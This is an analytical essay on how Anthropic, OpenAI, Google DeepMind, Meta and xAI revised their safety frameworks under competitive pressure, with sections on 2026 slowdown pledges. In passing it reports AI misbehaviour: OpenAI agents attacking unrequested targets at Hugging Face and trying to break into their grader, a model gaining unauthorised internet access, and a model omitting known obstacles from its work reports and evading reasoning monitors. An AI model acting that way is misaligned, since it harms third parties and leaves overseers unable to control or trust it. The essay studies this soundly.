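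The 2024 wording gave Anthropic much more room to lower its safeguards than the 2023 wording did. Suppose a well-meaning but careless rival trains a model that could help with biological weapons and protects it with weak filters, but nobody is in immediate danger. Anthropic would have had to keep its safeguards under the 2023 wording but could have lowered them under the 2024 wording. There is no public record of Anthropic using the exception in either version.

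### What a year of practice changed

Version 2.0 came with an admission. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its rules:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced a test of how well models work on their own without amending the policy that named the test.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
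- Its tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that these four lapses posed minimal risk. It changed the policy in response to three of them, for instance by extending the testing interval to six months, and began tracking the gaps in response to the other. It said the three-month limit had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. This fits Nelson and Winter's picture of a firm that responds to a poorly performing routine by looking for a similar one to replace it. Anthropic widened the competitor exception in the same version of the policy, but none of the four lapses gave it a reason to.

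Two small updates followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against any sophisticated insiders. The only insiders previously excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic said the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from one employee stealing it. That argument is sensible, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

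### Version 3.0 reverses the starting point

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections, from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The most demanding recommendations concern the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They include security at roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 4 is meant to stop thieves working for a state.

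Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and must add stronger ones only in certain circumstances. This change applies to future safeguards, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any already in place.

The policy describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay a model for safety. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay for as long as it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, and it must do at least as well as they do. The policy also requires a significant effort to match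 a single competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic can do so at a similar cost, but this doesn't necessarily mean delaying a model.

Both triggers for Anthropic's duty are hard to reach. One requires a clear lead, which will be unusual if Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies is right. The other requires every relevant competitor to have strong safeguards, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the duty. If five competitors decide independently and each is 80% likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

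In terms of the race games, Anthropic has moved from "start Safe, then copy" towards "start Unsafe, then copy", though this comparison is too harsh because Anthropic is keeping its current protections. If two companies both had the old policy, they would start with strong safeguards, and neither would have grounds to use its exception. Under the new policy, both would start with weaker safeguards and wait for evidence that the other had improved, so neither would improve, even though both had truthfully said they would match the other.

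The new policy also makes it harder to use competition as an argument inside the company. Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

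### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first reason is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models existed by the time it ended. Anthropic therefore had no clear evidence to persuade others.

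Ambiguous evidence is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a weak reason to give up pausing. Anthropic had already dealt with such evidence by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and by its own account the burden was reasonable. It could have done the same at later levels.

Anthropic's next reason was that governments had moved slowly and Washington had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The government help that Anthropic had counted on never came, so its 2023 bet failed. Yet its example had some influence, since laws in California, New York and the EU had begun to require similar frameworks.

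Lastly, Anthropic says that no company could build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. RAND describes its security level 5 as "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. That would be a good reason not to promise level 5, but the security that Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations is roughly level 4, which may be very expensive rather than impossible. RAND's judgement about level 5 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had no choice.

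In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was therefore revising the policy to avoid a loss it expected, before any rival had overtaken it because of a pause.

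Amodei conceded in November 2026 that the "race to the top", his term for pulling rivals towards better practices by example, still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, a careful developer that paused would lose only some of its influence, and the collective action argument is weaker than the policy suggests. But the developer might keep losing researchers and revenue and fall below second place.

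The public record contains little evidence that the government imposed the change. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic that same month, but over how the military could use the company's models, not whether it would pause. The administration's hostility to AI safety rules may still have made a pause seem commercially riskier, but outsiders cannot know whether anyone at Anthropic said so.

### A threshold that a company would rather not reach

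According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that expensive safeguards gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic set the test, judged the result, and had to adopt the safeguards if it found that it had reached the threshold. This hardly mattered when the evidence was clear, but when it was ambiguous, the company could honestly choose the reading that let it continue.

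The timing suggests that the pressure was real. The old policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

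More charitably, Anthropic may have preferred publishing regular reports to arguing about whether a model had crossed an unclear threshold. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its newer models whether or not they crossed AI R&D-4, and it published one such report on the same day as the announcement. Still, Anthropic changed the threshold just when it was about to constrain the company.

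The new threshold was also difficult to define. In April, version 3.1 clarified that AI had to double the rate of progress in models' overall ability, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined improvement is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A model that helps to produce an 81-fold improvement in one year has doubled the rate of progress.

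Version 3.4 also settled how to treat progress that depends on AI but is no faster than usual. Suppose that other causes of progress weaken until they would deliver half the usual rate, and AI tools double that rate. Progress then continues at the usual speed, although half of it depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the point at which progress speeds up dramatically and feeds on itself. The choice is defensible, but it means that Anthropic could come to depend heavily on its models for research without reaching the threshold.

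On 10 November 2026, nine days before it listed its shares, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. It based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It still did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself.

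METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, including passages withheld from the public. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. With the policy's ninefold baseline, that factor would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

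Lighter consequences may have made Anthropic more willing to declare that it had reached the threshold. It did so less than nine months after removing the heavier ones, which fits its argument about incentives. But its technology had also advanced. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that the disclosure was due more to securities law than to the safety policy.

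The declaration obliges Anthropic to follow a plan. The company must record its critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It must also pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic had set the last of these goals itself and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, had judged it complete on 6 October, almost three months ahead of target. It built an automated system to attack the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outside participants between April and September.

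Anthropic's plan did not require it to stop anything, but it soon slowed down anyway, on terms that it chose and could change. Thezvi had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would pace its development only if the whole industry did. A month later, besides the six-week training delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

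### Was it right to drop the pledge?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively. They defend it by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its pledge, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think a company should not retain commitments that it will not follow.

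The list's weak point is that it includes only an indefinite pause that ends in defeat. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period or until an outside reviewer had reported. The delay of November 2026 suggests that the company can tolerate a delay of at least six weeks. With a limited promise, it would have been honest about the constraints and still bound itself to do something.

They also credit Anthropic for reporting on models it uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any customer sees them. In their view, no other frontier company gives such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

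Their main objection to the change is that the pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk and then justifying a release would have the same effect. They are less worried than others because they never thought a pause very likely. But many people had read the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now trust its other commitments less.

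Critics also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything in return. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answered that objection. Anthropic had reason to hurry, because regulation was the main substitute for the pledge in version 3.0.

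Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode is less forgiving. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Calvin's list of grievances. It includes the end of the unilateral commitments, Anthropic's enormous spending on computing power and on speeding up its own research, and the lack of binding provisions on the internal use of models in its separate framework for complying with the law. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including a delay to the Mythos model, strict biological filters and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because Anthropic has given up money for safety on several occasions but has also removed the rule that would have forced it to do so.

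### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply before a rival released a system, because the rival needed only to be approaching a threshold. OpenAI's revision also removed persuasion from the framework's categories of severe risk.

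Google DeepMind had made a similar change two months earlier. When it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it presented the safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same approach a year later in version 3.0. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list.

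Meta's framework of February 2025 did not need a competitor clause because its definition of danger already depended on what other developers' models could do. Meta would stop developing a model that it judged critical, meaning one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model would not count as critical. The rule therefore weakens as other developers' models become more dangerous, even if Meta announces nothing and leaves the text unchanged.

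xAI published a draft in the same month that covered only future models not yet in development, and missed its own deadline of three months for a final version. The final text appeared in August 2025 and included numerical limits, which are easier to check than most companies' rules. One of them was very lenient. xAI would accept a model that lied in up to half the cases of a test designed to measure dishonesty under pressure.

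| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Had a rival moved first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sept 2023** | Anthropic publishes its framework, with a pledge to pause and an emergency exception | Tighter | To make safeguards a condition of launch and set an example | No |
| **Oct 2024** | Anthropic extends the exception to any rival near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and tests half as often | Looser | Rushed tests and rigid rules; these do not explain the wider exception | No known earlier clause |
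| **Feb 2025** | Google DeepMind makes its adoption of safeguards depend partly on other developers | Looser | Safeguards protect society only if all developers have them | Yes, Anthropic |
| **Feb 2025** | Meta publishes its first framework, limited at the critical level to unique dangers | Tighter than having none | A promise made at an international summit | Yes, several had frameworks |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI adds its competitor clause and stops tracking persuasion | Looser | Rivals may release risky systems without comparable safeguards | Yes, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
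| **May 2025** | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser | Theft by insiders is not the main danger at this level | No link to a rival |
| **Aug 2025** | xAI replaces its draft with a final policy that has numerical limits | Tighter | A promise made at the same summit | Yes, several had frameworks |
| **Sept 2025** | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Tighter | New evidence about risks | No, OpenAI had moved the other way |
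| **Feb 2026** | Anthropic drops its pause pledge and adds Risk Reports and public goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, and safeguards no company can build alone | Yes, Google DeepMind had a similar condition |
| **April 2026** | Anthropic lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given | No link to a rival |
| **May 2026** | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed | To track the real danger better | No link to a rival |
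| **July 2026** | Anthropic narrows its research threshold, and shows unredacted reports to at least 200 staff instead of all cleared staff | Looser | Difficulty of definition, and secrecy in a growing company | No link to a rival |

The May 2026 change shows why it can be hard to say whether a revision tightened or loosened a policy. The old wording covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that could replace a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. That is harder to meet than the old requirement of significant help, but the weapon now needs to be only as bad as COVID-19, which makes that part of the threshold easier to meet.

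Anthropic, the company that talked most about a race to the top, wrote a general exception for competition before Google DeepMind and OpenAI did. It added the clause in October 2024, when its rivals had none, which doesn't fit well with the popular explanation that careless rivals dragged it down. Another popular explanation is that the new government in Washington changed the political climate. That government took office in January 2025, too late to explain Anthropic's clause, though it could have influenced those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

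Those two may have copied Anthropic, but the wording of all three clauses differs, and a common cause is also plausible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that came close to the best American ones, and the industry suddenly had a rival that was unlikely to adopt American safeguards. Either explanation would account for the clauses appearing within a few months of each other, and the published texts are not enough to tell which is right.

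### What outside measurements show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration on matters such as testing, security and research. It used a detailed rubric for each promise and gave credit only for conduct that a company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

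A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. Security is also the area where companies have the best reason to disclose nothing. The 16 companies include Adobe, Nvidia and Salesforce, which were not racing to build the most capable models, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of the race. A single round of scores also can't show whether the companies' conduct was getting better or worse.

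The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, covers several years. It gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators of openness about matters such as training data, computing power and a model's effects. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The rise in 2024 was probably due in part to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which led several to disclose things for the first time. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The fall of about 18 points therefore reflects a harder test and a different group of companies as well as less openness.

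Comparing only the six companies in all three editions removes one of these problems. Among them, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025. All six faced the same new indicators, so a harder test cannot easily explain the change in order, though it could have suited some companies better than others. Competition is a likely reason the two companies became more secretive, because details of training data and computing power would help rivals. But the index measures openness in general, and a company can be open about its data and still be careless about dangerous capabilities.

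The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went further in July 2026 and found that companies were "moving the goalposts". The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and has since campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence. It is therefore not a neutral judge, and would regard almost any loosening of a safety policy as a failure.

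The charge is easy to check against Anthropic's log, which does not depend on the institute's opinions. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in March 2025, and in February, April and July 2026. The February change raised the threshold two weeks after the company admitted it was having difficulty showing that it was still below the old one. The July change excluded a case in which the company might otherwise have had to declare the threshold crossed. Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold anyway, which a company determined to avoid that declaration would be unlikely to do.

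## When do competing AI companies become more careful?

Competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals adopting one company's careful practices so as not to lose recruits, customers or good publicity. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits a tension, because a company's example has the most influence when it leads, yet staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi concludes that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best current practices are inadequate.

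### How a careful practice could spread

Rivals can copy a safety technique once its inventor publishes it. In October 2023 Anthropic used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate a small model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and by mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published larger versions. An academic group had published a similar result a few weeks before Anthropic, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit. Copying the technique took only some researchers' time and computing power, and it didn't delay any launches.

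Recruitment could in principle spread costlier safety practices, because the developers compete for the same few thousand people. Amodei says rivals show interest when his recruits tell them why they chose Anthropic, but he names no practice that spread this way, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He also hears mainly from people who accepted Anthropic's offer. A researcher who chose a rival for its higher pay or faster releases would give Anthropic the opposite message. OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had when they revolted in 2023, but they used it to restore a chief executive, not to change a safety practice.

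Amodei says only that customers sometimes have a similar effect. As in the game with news outlets, customers reward safety when they bear the risk themselves. A business that gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) access to its records wants the agent to follow its instructions, and may pay more for one that does. It has much less reason to pay for filters against biological weapons, because those filters protect everyone, not just customers.

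The press and the public can react only to what they know, so Amodei also counts on companies publishing detailed analyses of their risks. Thezvi values the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, because they often contain facts that embarrass the company or alarm everyone else. But he doubts that a law requiring such reports could stop xAI or Meta from writing empty ones. If he is right, publicity works best on the companies that already disclose the most.

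### What spread with the safety frameworks

Anthropic has a better claim to having spread safety frameworks than any other practice. About a dozen companies had published one by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete closely with Anthropic for researchers, published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's first version, as we would expect if companies publish frameworks to attract researchers. Meta and xAI also compete for researchers, but they waited until February 2025.

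A promise to governments explains that date better. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Most of the remaining frameworks appeared close to that deadline, though several signatories, including China's Zhipu, missed it. There was no penalty for missing it, so the companies that published were following governments' expectations rather than being forced to act. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, since its published policy gave officials an example of what to ask for.

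The form of the frameworks spread well, since a company can adopt the vocabulary of thresholds in a few weeks. Promising to stop is harder because the company must accept that it might lose a product. Signatories to the Seoul agreement promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Google DeepMind then made its safeguards depend partly on what others did, Meta limited its critical category to unique dangers, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

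There is some evidence that actual safeguards spread too. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and two months later OpenAI launched an agent with its own high-level biological safeguards. OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic, because both companies' models were getting better at biology in the same months and both companies had already written rules for that case.

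The most recent example is the promise to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic made it in September 2026 and OpenAI soon matched it, but as in the earlier cases, the promise spread faster than it was carried out. Neither company has given the evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, according to thezvi, who attributes this to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

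### When a developer's own agents attack

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system grading them. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, and he argues that every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

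Few people would have noticed the same behaviour in a weaker system. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was arguing for a policy when he made this forecast. The incident itself is better evidence, because it showed that the agents would pursue a goal well outside their instructions without anyone intending it.

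Another OpenAI model gained limited internet access without authorisation in September. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it tightened its security, barred the models from the internet and used its own agents to look for remaining weaknesses, which it then fixed. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

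METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came nearly two months later, just before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

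The replacement was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. In its published assessment, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported similar results for the two models on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. GPT-6.2 may well be better than the shelved version. But OpenAI shelved that version partly because of problems with honest reporting, and on this measure the model it released was worse than GPT-6 Astra.

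### The promises to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outside evaluators confirm that this had been done. He did not ask anyone to stop training.

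He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He wrote that trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the time gained from a slowdown to study the actual problem. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

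Three leaders of competing AI companies endorsed the essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called it the right path at 7 p.m. That left little time to negotiate terms. Hassabis noted that the details still needed work, and none of the three set a date for slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election trick.

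Competition law was an obstacle to a joint slowdown because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, so a company that wanted to slow down immediately had to do it alone.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by six weeks, to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment projects from teams that make models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). According to Lotz, the company will postpone the training run again if it is not satisfied in January.

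Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to research its successors. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a small step towards a legal speed limit.

The 14-day wait probably delays Anthropic's progress by much less than 14 days. The company can keep using its previous model for research, so it loses only the advantage of the new one. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one, the company would lose about 2.8 days of work at the old pace (14 × 0.2). The rule would begin to matter if each generation were several times as useful as the last, which is the case Amodei fears.

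### OpenAI's answer

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, and raising the limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

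OpenAI wants to base those thresholds partly on perplexity, which it considers the closest available approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came next at each of N points, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

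A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it one third would have a perplexity of 3. Lower is better. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it can show progress that would not appear in pass-or-fail exam results.

It also has weaknesses as a legal or industrial limit. The figure depends on the text, so a company could choose a harder text to stay under a limit, and a model that saw the text in training will score too well. Later stages of training can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary writing. OpenAI says that other tests should accompany this measure, and that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

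OpenAI plans to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing information about capability can make a race between less hostile rivals safer. But OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". A company cannot match a rival's caution without knowing about it, and perplexity figures would not show how cautious a rival is.

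### What the critics say

Tech Trenches, a newsletter about software, makes the fullest case against Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody will see when training starts. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety and which as capability, and so what the 14-day rule covers. Amodei says an evaluator could judge that distinction, but he does not say anyone will check the 14 days.

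Anthropic had disclosed the delay before 30 November, too. Its prospectus of 26 October listed among the risks to investors its recent decision to delay a pretraining run for more than a month to protect its model from theft. Five weeks later, the same decision was presented as evidence of Anthropic's responsibility.

This objection can be partly answered, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that an employee would probably expose a fake after such a public statement. These are good reasons to believe that there is a delay, but weaker evidence of its length, because an employee may know when a run started without knowing when it would otherwise have started.

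The critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. These releases don't contradict his pledge, which was to slow the improvement of models, not to stop selling them. But they do mean that the pledge has not yet cost Anthropic much, because a delay to pretraining affects revenue only months later, when the next model is late.

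Google's releases make it harder to tell whether the industry slowed. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost, and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks it third, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Neon scored 61, only one point more than the previous Gemini model, while costing about 17% less per task. Several small releases can add up to less progress than one large one, so the number of releases is weak evidence of how fast Google was advancing. Still, a company in third place has an obvious reason to keep going while the leaders wait.

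Anthropic's faster progress makes the delay look smaller. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

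Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the whole approach is too modest. He calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and then a serious attempt at an international agreement. Even by Amodei's September estimate of a year or two, Anthropic would need nine to seventeen six-week delays.

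Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes the related argument that if Anthropic thinks fast development of advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in someone else's, dropping out makes matters worse.

This argument rules out dropping out, but not a delay. Suppose that Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first, so that the overall chance of a good result is 70%. Suppose also that a delay would raise its own figure from 80% to 90%. If q is its chance of still getting there first, the delay pays off when

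0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.7

This holds when q is above one third. Anthropic could therefore justify losing a good deal of its lead for that much extra safety. That conclusion depends on whether Anthropic is actually safer than its rivals, and every developer in the race can convince itself that it is safer.

### Incidents, staff, reputation and self-interest

The record contains several costly steps, and what came before each of them differs.

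| Step in 2026 | What came just before | How the company itself benefits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June** | Its own judgement that the model was too dangerous for the public | Less blame for misuse | Four months and, by Amodei's account, a significant part of its lead |
| **OpenAI pauses training, September** | A model's unauthorised access to the internet | Lower risk of another incident | 11 days |
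| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September** | Disappointing results on keeping within authorisation | Customers do not get an agent they would distrust | Nearly two months without an upgrade |
| **Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January** | No incident at the company, according to Amodei | Better protection for its most valuable asset | At least six weeks |
| **Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait, November** | Evidence that AI was speeding up its research | More time to find faults in a model before relying on it | Probably a few days of progress for each model |

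Incidents best explain OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI paused soon after the unauthorised access, addressed the fault behind it, and resumed once it was satisfied with the repair, without waiting for a solution to the wider problem of agents that exceed their instructions. Incidents also seem to have influenced Anthropic, since Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. But they cannot explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos months before that attack.

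Staff pressure is the hardest to assess. Amodei says he and his employees have grappled with the risks since Anthropic's founding, and the need to recruit gives executives a reason to listen to staff. But no public evidence links any step in the table to threatened resignations or lost candidates. Employees may matter more for keeping a company to its promises than for prompting new steps, because they would notice if it broke one.

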